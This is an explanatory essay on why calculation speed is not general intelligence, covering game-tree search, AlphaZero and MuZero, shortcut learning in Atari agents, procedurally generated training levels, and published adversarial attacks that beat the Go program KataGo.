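# Why calculation speed is not general intelligence: narrow systems, transfer and learning in unfamiliar domains

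## Calculation speed, narrow skill and general ability

A machine can calculate extremely fast while having almost no general intelligence. A phone's calculator app can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, while the phone's owner would need a pencil and several minutes. But the app contains only instructions for arithmetic, so it could not play cards even on a faster chip. The owner can hear the rules of an unfamiliar card game once, lose a few hands and start playing sensibly.

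In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of first encounter, using board games instead of cards. They wrote 121 variations on games like tic-tac-toe, changing the size of the board, the number of pieces placed per turn, or the rule for winning (in some versions, whoever completes a line loses). In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of these games against each other, one round per game. A model of a player who looks one move ahead, and who weighs progress towards a line against blocking the opponent, predicted their moves better than either a model that searches about five moves deep or one that picks moves at random. So the newcomers calculated very little but still played with a purpose. All the games involved placing pieces on a grid, which most people have done before, so the result applies to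 new games within a familiar genre, not to wholly unfamiliar tasks.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People use the word "fast" for three different quantities. *Calculation speed* is the number of basic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a machine performs per second. The *total number of operations* is what a job costs from start to finish, however long it takes. The *time to an answer* is how long somebody waits for the result. For a machine that is never idle, they fit together simply:

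time to an answer = total operations ÷ calculation speed

A job can therefore finish sooner because the machine is faster, or because the job needs fewer operations.

A machine that performs a billion additions per second takes about 17 minutes to add all the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one after another. A thousand such machines, each adding its own block of a billion numbers, do almost the same number of additions in total but finish in about a second. An old machine that performs only a million operations per second finishes even sooner if it uses a schoolbook formula, which multiplies the last number by the number after it and halves the result.

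| | Operations per second | Total operations | Time to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modern machine, adding number by number | 1 billion | about 1 trillion | about 17 minutes |
| A thousand modern machines, one block each | 1 trillion together | about 1 trillion | about 1 second |
| One old machine, using the formula | 1 million | 3 | 3 millionths of a second |

The old machine finishes first because somebody gave it a better algorithm. An *algorithm* is a set of instructions for getting from an input to a result, such as long multiplication or a procedure for putting books in alphabetical order. The formula works because the numbers from 1 to a trillion pair off (1 with a trillion, 2 with a trillion less one, and so on) and every pair has the same sum. Running the modern machine's addition program for a century would not reveal this pattern.

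Engineers count large computations in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. A petaFLOP per second is a calculation speed of 10^15 operations per second. A machine that keeps this up for a day performs about 10^20 FLOP, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The two units have almost identical names, and people mix them up. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs", use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead*, reproduces a message whose writer put the human brain at about 10^16 "flops" and the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at about 10^23. The writer concluded that the training had used ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is probably a rate and the GPT-3 figure a total. Dividing the total by the rate gives ten million seconds, or a little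 under four months of a brain working at the assumed rate.

Even the "fast" in the title used by Collins and colleagues has little to do with fast hardware. Their model of a novice ran nearly 40,000 times faster than a standard tree-search program, but it also evaluated almost 10,000 times fewer board positions, and that accounts for most of the difference. (Waiting matters too. A system may sit idle while a web page loads or a person approves a step, and no increase in calculation speed shortens that.)

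### Skill and general ability

A *skill* is competence at a particular task, such as multiplying, translating from French or playing bridge. *General ability* is the capacity to become competent in many different domains, including ones nobody prepared the system for. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidate definitions of intelligence and finds that none is widely accepted.

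High skill is weak evidence of general ability because there is more than one way to acquire it. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill without general reasoning. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam has this kind of skill. It therefore helps to consider how much practice a score required. In an experiment from *Language and Experience* (2025), people tried ten unfamiliar games with ten lives. The median participant solved nine. A standard program that learns by trial and error, starting from scratch, did not complete a single level with the same number of lives. Another program, which the researchers designed as a model of human learning, solved all ten games, so the results did not simply divide people from machines.

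A *narrow system* is competent only at the task or small family of tasks that its makers built or trained it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of such tasks.

Many systems fall between narrow and fully general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks. They put AlphaGo at G.1 because it only plays the board game Go. A Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because driving combines several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, gets G.3 because it handles work as different as translation and giving advice. The grades don't measure how well a system performs. AlphaGo outplayed the best human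 players, yet it has a lower grade than ChatGPT-3.5, which needed people to check its facts.

Other measures of narrowness give different results. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures it by how much human adjustment a system needs, so a system that requires a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that requires ten. By that standard, most of today's broadly trained models still count as narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself general only in a limited sense. If that is right, people may not belong at the top of any such scale. It is more informative to ask how general a system is, and across which domains, than whether it is general.

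### Models, agents and tests

Most current AI systems acquire their skills through *training*, in which a program processes examples and repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings, called *weights*, so that the model makes fewer errors. *Running* a trained model, or inference, means giving it an input and getting an output, normally without changing the weights. For instance, a spam filter trains on a large collection of labelled emails and then runs each time a new email arrives.

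According to Bengio and colleagues, the initial stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computation. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, perform more operations per question and usually take longer to respond.

A *language model*, such as GPT-3, is a model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and transform text. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, acts on its surroundings and adapts to what happens, with little or no human oversight. The term has no standard definition, but this one is close to the wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that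 independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model directing its own process and choosing its own tools. An agent need not contain a language model; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, treat AlphaGo as an agent.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that works in a web browser. The harness lets the assistant search, open pages and write notes. It also stores the list of sources between steps, requires the user's approval before the assistant submits a form, and stops the run at a time limit.

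The harness is not part of the model's weights, but it can change an agent's score a great deal, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because with 50 tasks those scores represent one success and six, and the comparison did not equalise the computation that the two harnesses used. In a better-controlled comparison, which Gertler and colleagues also cite, a single package of changes to a harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks.

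A *benchmark*, such as SWE-Bench Mobile, is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A *held-out test* is one whose items stayed hidden from the system and its developers during training, like a spelling test of words the teacher never set as homework. Otherwise, a model may have trained on the test questions, and a high score may reflect memory. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose such contamination.

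### General methods and general systems

"General" is also ambiguous, as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one learning procedure that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) suggests moves and estimates the outcome of the game. A search uses those suggestions to pick a move. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the results of the games and the moves the search favored. The researchers gave the program no knowledge of how to play each game beyond its rules. They used the same network design and the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration,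 which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

But they trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. The chess instance takes in chess positions and outputs chess moves. It has no skill at Go. To produce a Go player, they had to run the training again, using 5,000 chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network on them. AlphaZero is a *general training method*, but each system it produces is narrow. A *general trained system* would play all the games with one set of weights.

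The speed of this learning, like the speed of calculation, needs careful interpretation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go in days, while people take years. That is correct in clock time, but people learn from far less experience. Each AlphaZero training run used 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. Someone who looked at one position per second, day and night, would need about 90 years to see them all.

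Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, apply the distinction between method and system to the whole field of game-playing AI. DreamerV3, a more recent learning program, used one configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each, so, like AlphaZero, it is a general method rather than a general system. Gato, by contrast, was a single trained network that played Atari video games, controlled a robot and handled language. *Game-TARS* (2025) tested one trained model on browser games, the shooter Doom and 3D simulators that it had not seen in training, although the browser results are the best of at least five runs.

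The leading models of late 2026 are broader still. Luo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have faced unfamiliar games without written instructions, and that developers also use these models to build games. Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a playable shooter from one prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback.

A single system can have many skills merely because its makers trained it on many domains. Evidence of general ability has to come from a domain it was not trained on, and from how much help and practice it needs there.

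Three questions remain about how computation relates to general ability. What does speed add when a working method already exists, as in a calculator app or a chess engine? What can't speed provide in an unknown domain, where nobody has yet told the machine which actions are possible or what counts as success? And how can computation still help produce general ability, given that the broadest systems so far came out of enormous training runs that use the same additions and multiplications a phone performs?

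## What faster search can and cannot solve

Speed helps most when someone has already supplied a method that would find the answer given enough time. One such method is *search*, which means generating possible solutions and checking them. Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-dial bicycle lock can try all 1,000 combinations, and a machine that tries a thousand per second would open the lock within a second. But each extra dial multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so with twelve dials the same machine could need more than 30 years.

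### How a program looks ahead

In a board game, the possibilities are sequences of moves. As *Learning to Play* recounts, Alan Turing proposed the classic design for a chess program in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The design combines a search, which plays out moves in advance, with an *evaluation function*, which gives a position a numerical score. The program chooses a move in four steps:

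1. It lists every legal move in the current position.
2. It lists every legal reply to each of those moves, then every answer to each reply, and so on. The result is a branching structure called a *game tree*. Each level of the tree is one *half-move*, a single move by one player.
3. It stops at a chosen depth and scores the positions there. A very simple evaluation function counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.
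4. It passes the scores back up the tree. Where the program is to move, a position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest.

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 1 and 9. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, and the program plays A.

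The program could have reached this decision without looking at the 9. Once it has found that A is worth 3 and that one reply holds B to 1, the other reply to B no longer matters, because Black can already make B worse than A. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It skips only branches that cannot affect the decision, so the program gets the same score as a full search to the same depth.

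The scores can still be wrong, for example if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured a defended pawn, White is a pawn ahead by piece count, but Black is about to take the queen. The chess program Stockfish therefore plays out pending captures and checks before it scores a position, as Silver and colleagues describe.

### Why the work outgrows the machine

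If each position offers *b* moves and the program looks *d* half-moves ahead, the bottom of the search tree contains about b^d positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two half-moves ahead produces about 1,225 positions, four produces about 1.5 million, and eight produces about 2.3 trillion.

Alpha-beta pruning can greatly reduce the number of positions a program has to examine. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives the best case as about b^(d/2) positions, where b is the number of moves available in each position and d is the search depth in half-moves. To reach it, the program must always try the best move first. It then has to consider every option for one player but only one good reply for the other, so the tree effectively branches on every second half-move. Searching eight half-moves of chess would then take about 1.5 million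 positions instead of 2.3 trillion. In practice the best move isn't known in advance, so Stockfish approximates this ordering by running a shallow search first and using its results to sort the moves for a deeper one.

Speeding up a machine by a given factor adds only a fixed number of levels to its search. If it can check 1,000 times as many positions in the same time, the extra depth *x* satisfies b^x = 1,000, where b is the average number of moves searched at each position, so x = log 1,000 ÷ log b. The current depth does not appear in the formula, so the gain is the same whether the program was looking four half-moves ahead or forty.

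| Problem | Cases to check | Gain from a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of *n* yes-or-no choices | 2^n | about 10 more choices |
| Chess, plain search | 35^d | about 2 more half-moves |
| Chess, ideal pruning | 35^(d/2) | about 4 more half-moves |
| Go (about 250 moves per position), plain search | 250^d | about 1.25 more half-moves |
| Go, ideal pruning | 250^(d/2) | about 2.5 more half-moves |

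A machine that is 1,000 times faster can add up a list of numbers 1,000 times as long in the same time. But in chess, a plain search that now reaches eight half-moves would need about 37 successive speed-ups of 1,000 times each to reach the end of an 80-half-move game.

Still, a few half-moves can matter a lot between strong players. In 1988 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It examined about 700,000 positions per second, while Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million. By the formula above, that increase adds about 1.5 half-moves to a plain search, or three with ideal pruning. The team also improved the evaluation function, so speed does not explain the whole difference between beating a grandmaster and beating the world champion.

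### Draughts, where calculation was enough

Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer calculation that draughts, which North Americans call checkers, is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team began in 1989 and ran computers almost continuously, apart from a break between 1996 and 2001, using more than 200 processors at the peak.

They worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they calculated the correct result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. Each position leads either to others whose result they already had or to a repetition, which is a draw. This gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forward from the openings until the lines of play reached positions in the database.

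The forward search took on the order of 10^14 position checks, or about one for every five million positions in the game. The team saved so much work partly by proving only what the final result required. After one of Black's opening moves, for example, White has a reply that leads to a draw, so the researchers only had to show that White's six other replies are no better for White than a draw. They didn't have to work out whether any of those replies would lose.

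The rules also kept the problem small. A player who can capture must do so, which often leaves only one legal move. Captures also clear the board quickly, so play soon reaches a position with ten pieces or fewer, whose result is already in the database. The team also looked only for a strategy that never loses from the starting position, rather than the best move in every possible position.

Faster hardware helped. Schaeffer and colleagues took seven years to compute the checkers database for up to eight pieces, finishing in 1996, and repeated the work in a month in 2001. But the choice of method made a much bigger difference. They estimated that alpha-beta search alone, even with perfect pruning and very optimistic assumptions about checkers, would have had to examine about 10^21 positions, ten million times as many as their actual forward search.

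"Checkers Is Solved" puts the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50. If the effort of a proof grew in proportion to the number of positions, solving chess would take between six and ten successive thousandfold speed-ups over the search that solved checkers. Chess programs therefore have to play well without a proof.

### Fewer positions, more arithmetic

For decades the strongest chess programs combined very fast search with human knowledge. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero faced in 2017, scored a position by adding up human-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. It also used rules of thumb to skip unpromising lines. One was to check whether a player would still be comfortably ahead after passing instead of moving. If so, the program stopped examining that line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. The assumption usually holds,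 but in some endgames every legal move makes the player's position worse, so this shortcut, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can produce a wrong answer.

AlphaZero used a neural network to guide its search. It ran a series of simulated games from the current position, favouring moves that the network rated as promising, moves that had scored well so far and moves it had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network scored it, and the program used that score to update the average for each move that led there. It then played the move it had visited most often. Averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax, the rule in step 4 that assumes each player chooses their best move, can carry a single large error to the top of the tree.

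| | Positions per second | How it scored a position | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 100 to 200 million | Features designed by people | Specially built chess chips |
| Stockfish 8 (2017 match) | 70 million | Features designed by people | 64 threads on ordinary processors |
| AlphaZero (2017 match) | 80,000 | Neural network trained by self-play | 4 specialised AI chips |

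With a minute per move, Stockfish could examine about 4.2 billion positions and AlphaZero about 4.8 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. Its strength also rose faster than Stockfish's when both programs had more time per move, according to Silver and colleagues.

AlphaZero searched fewer, better-chosen positions than Stockfish, but it did far more arithmetic on each one. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of its network as 27.6 million weights. The network applies most of them at each of the board's 64 squares, so one evaluation takes roughly 3.5 billion multiplications and additions. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second across 64 threads, which left each thread only a few thousand processor cycles per position. These rough estimates imply that AlphaZero's machine did hundreds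 of times more arithmetic per second than Stockfish's. Because the hardware was so unequal, the match cannot settle which program got more strength out of each operation.

A test by Ruoss and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of how a program uses its calculation. They ran Stockfish 16, a later version, either for 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately or for 1.5 seconds on the position as a whole. With about 30 legal moves per position, the total time is about the same. But in a tournament between programs, the whole-position search rated 224 points higher on Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, which corresponds to winning about 78% of the points in a match. This is probably because a single search can abandon bad moves early and spend the time on good ones.

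### Playing without looking ahead

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network can play without look-ahead. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict those scores. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate, without working through the opponent's replies.

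This program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization cannot explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches a position not in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

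The program also had trouble finishing games. In an overwhelming position, the network rates many moves as about equally good, so the program could switch between winning plans and sometimes fail to win. The researchers dealt with this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the published version did use a little search.

The network had also learned from a great deal of search. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to score the training moves. This search was done before the game, and the network stored an approximation of its results. That is useful when one trained network will play many games, but the network was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that had scored its training moves, solving 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles against Stockfish's 99.8%.

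Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) soon improved on this in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, with networks built for playing strength and a design adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks played better than their own at a similar size and needed fewer operations. In one of Monroe and the team's examples, a network recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down, and found the only move that saved the draw. A program that relies on look-ahead can struggle with fortresses, because nothing decisive happens within the depth it searches.

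Search still adds a lot to a good network. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it chose the move with the best predicted outcome, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. Search raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, from 2418 to 2858. Stockfish started with search and added a neural network later. By version 16, it scored positions with a small network designed to be fast enough for a search that examines millions of them.

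### The argument over combinatorial explosion

The rapid growth of search trees was central to a dispute about AI long before any of these programs existed. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He argued that the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that it quickly cancels out any gain in computer power. The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

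Lighthill accepted that some programs worked, but he thought this was because people had filled them with detailed knowledge of one subject, and that attempts at general problem-solving had failed. Chess was one of his main examples. The best programs of the time played like good club amateurs, and he credited even that to the intelligence of the people who had written their evaluation functions. He wrote that the computer itself offered only "its speed, reliability and biddability".

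The usual way to reduce the explosion is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, gave the example in the same volume of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going first to London. The rule is not always right, but it saves the traveller from considering every road in Britain. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. He also thought that Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs. Their mistakes usually came from never examining the right line of play, and less often from misjudging a position at the end of one, so choosing what to examine mattered more than the evaluation function.

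The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who also replied to Lighthill, objected that a heuristic is worth studying even if a person supplied it. But he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own.

Lighthill was right about the arithmetic, since a thousandfold speed-up still adds only about two half-moves to a plain chess search. His description of chess programs also fits Deep Blue rather well, because people designed its evaluation function and the machine supplied the speed, but the combination played much better than he seems to have expected. AlphaZero is harder to reconcile with his account because its network learned from self-play which moves were worth searching. The heuristics no longer had to come from people, at least in games with fixed rules, although each network was still trained for only one game.

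People also had to give AlphaZero the rules of the game. Its search used them to work out which moves were legal, what position would follow each move, when the game was over and who had won. Without that information, a search has no tree to explore, however fast the machine is.

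## Why narrow systems fail when the task changes

Suppose two friends who play chess borrow a rule from shogi that lets a player later return a captured piece to the board as their own. They may play badly at first, but they can start right away. AlphaZero's chess program could not play this game, even on a faster computer, because several of its parts fit only ordinary chess.

### The parts of a game-playing system

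AlphaZero's chess program has five main parts. Silver and colleagues supplied four of them by hand, and training produced the fifth.

| Part | Where it came from | Effect of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | The researchers described each position with 119 grids of numbers | No grid records captured pieces |
| Move set | The researchers listed 4,672 possible moves | The list has no move for putting a piece back |
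| Rules | The researchers supplied a simulator that works out legal moves, new positions and results | The simulator never produces the new moves |
| Reward | The researchers scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 | None |
| Learned weights | Training adjusted them over 44 million games of self-play | The weights misjudge positions, because a captured piece can now return |

Other changes affect different parts of the program. If the friends agreed that whoever gets checkmated wins, the input format and the move set would still work. But someone would have to reverse the reward, and the program would keep choosing moves that now lead towards a loss until further training changed its weights.

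The researchers did this kind of work themselves when they moved between games. Their shogi program uses 362 input grids, some of which count captured pieces, while their Go program uses 17. They kept the same training method, but supplied a separate input format, move set and rules for each game and trained a separate network for each.

### Learning the rules from play

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, does without the simulator in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a neural network that learns from play. The program looks ahead in three steps:

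1. It converts what it observes, such as a board or the latest screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. For each move it considers, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. From each hidden state, it predicts which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

Training adjusts MuZero's network only to make its predictions of rewards, good moves and outcomes more accurate, so the hidden state does not have to contain a recognisable picture of the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

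People still had to supply the input format, the list of possible actions, the reward and a working copy of each game. The copy provided the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions MuZero generated while planning. For each Atari game, the main version also used 20 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years at the normal 60 frames per second. A version designed to need less play used 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

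A learned model can also be less accurate than the real rules. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had far more time to search than in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, presumably because the model's predictions were less accurate there. If the rules of a game changed after training, MuZero would keep making predictions based on the old rules until further training corrected it.

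### Right moves for the wrong reasons

A system can also fail when its input format, move set and reward all still fit the task. In the video game Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. A program could therefore learn to return the ball by tracking either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and would earn the same points either way.

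*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Pong that distinguishes following the ball from following the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the program's side. This should not trouble a person who watches the ball, but it lowered the scores of trained programs, which had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The usual method of inspecting the networks, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence a decision, would not have exposed the problem because it marks the ball and both paddles.

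In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many failures of neural networks have this same cause. A *shortcut* is a rule that works in the situations seen in training but not in others that people would consider part of the same task. If two rules choose the same action in every training situation, they earn the same reward even if they would act differently elsewhere, so the reward cannot favour the rule its designers intended.

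An early experiment used Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading program that learns by trial and error, on the standard game and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own program, also called Schema Networks, which learns rules of cause and effect (for example, that the ball destroys a brick when it hits one) and uses them to plan.

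| Version of Breakout | A3C, images only | A3C, images and object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

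Without A3C's score on the standard game, nobody can calculate how much the changes lowered its score. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount for Atari games, so some of its low scores may reflect too little training. The comparison is better evidence that a program can carry knowledge from one version of the game to another than that A3C lost a skill.

Blüml and colleagues ran a much larger test with programs trained on 200 million frames per game. They built more than 224 altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, for instance, the player guides a chicken across a road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. Across variations of 17 games, every type of program they tested scored lower overall than on the originals.

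The researchers also recruited about 130 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. On average, people scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study. IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the programs that learned directly from screen images, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. But the researchers had picked games that they expected people to cope with and on which most programs did worse after the change, so the comparison shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are across all possible changes.

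Some programs received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw images. Colour changes did not affect these programs, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. The best one, which made its decisions with a readable tree of rules, had its score fall by 20% overall.

### Training on more varied levels

One remedy is to vary the training until the shortcut stops working. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a computer program. The researchers trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on new levels.

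Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, this gap closed only after agents trained on as many as 10,000 levels. A person who had finished 100 levels of a platform game would expect to be able to finish the next one.

In another experiment, the agents played the same levels in the same order every time, much as they do in an ordinary Atari game. They got through the first several levels in most games and appeared to be learning to play. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents' scores fell sharply, which suggests they had mostly memorised what to do on particular levels.

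Larger networks did better on unseen levels than smaller networks trained on the same number of levels, so extra computation helped here. But the unseen levels all came from the same generator as the training levels and followed the same rules. An agent that handles them has learned one game well, and it may still fail if the rules change.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned from a huge variety of positions and plays far better than any person, but it still has a weakness that amateurs can learn to exploit. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

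*Adversarial policies* are programs that learn to beat one particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes one trained by playing repeatedly against a copy of the Go program KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. Its strategy is weak in general but very effective against KataGo. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo continues to predict a win many moves after its position has become hopeless.

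The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how many continuations it explores. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attack could still succeed when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider this a likely cause of the weakness. Playing against an identical opponent may lead KataGo to explore too little, so it can settle on a way of evaluating groups that fails on rings. If both sides misjudge rings, neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake, just as a program loses no points in ordinary Pong for tracking the wrong paddle.

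KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. The new versions reliably beat the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against them, and against a version they had trained themselves through nine rounds of attack and defence.

| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
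| KataGo, December 2023 | Tempts KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A ring attack with a larger group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | A ring attack trained from an early version of the original attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | The ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

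The attackers took little computation to train. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. To check whether KataGo's older network design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but ring attacks beat that program too.

With the defences, the programs nearly always beat the attacks they had trained against, and they were harder to beat when they searched more. But they had to learn to stop each variant of the ring attack more or less separately, even though the variants look almost the same to a person and are about equally easy for a person to stop.

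Later work has continued to change the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) combines transformer layers with the older design to improve the recognition of patterns that span the whole board, which made programs stronger at several board games. Greater strength in ordinary games does not prove that the weakness is gone, however, because KataGo was already superhuman when the attacks began. To test for the weakness, researchers would need to try training a new attacker to beat the improved program.

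KataGo remains formidable in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, and five hours per game against KataGo's 20 seconds per move. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Shin avoiding fights and protecting his lead in the deciding game. This strategy is sensible for a player with a head start and does not depend on KataGo misjudging rings of stones.

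### When a narrow system is good enough

A narrow system is often the right choice. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It can't play Go, but biologists only need it to predict structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Although it has to handle new proteins, its task doesn't change, because the input is always a sequence and the output is always a shape. The laws of physics that govern folding also stay the same from one protein to the next, so the parts of the program that people designed don't go out of date.

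KataGo is useful to a Go player who wants to review a game. Its weakness matters more when an opponent is looking for it or when nobody checks the program's advice.

People use shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers in education and animal psychology have described similar behaviour. A British driver who hires a car in France may reach for the gear stick with the wrong hand for the first hour, because a habit that always worked at home doesn't work there.

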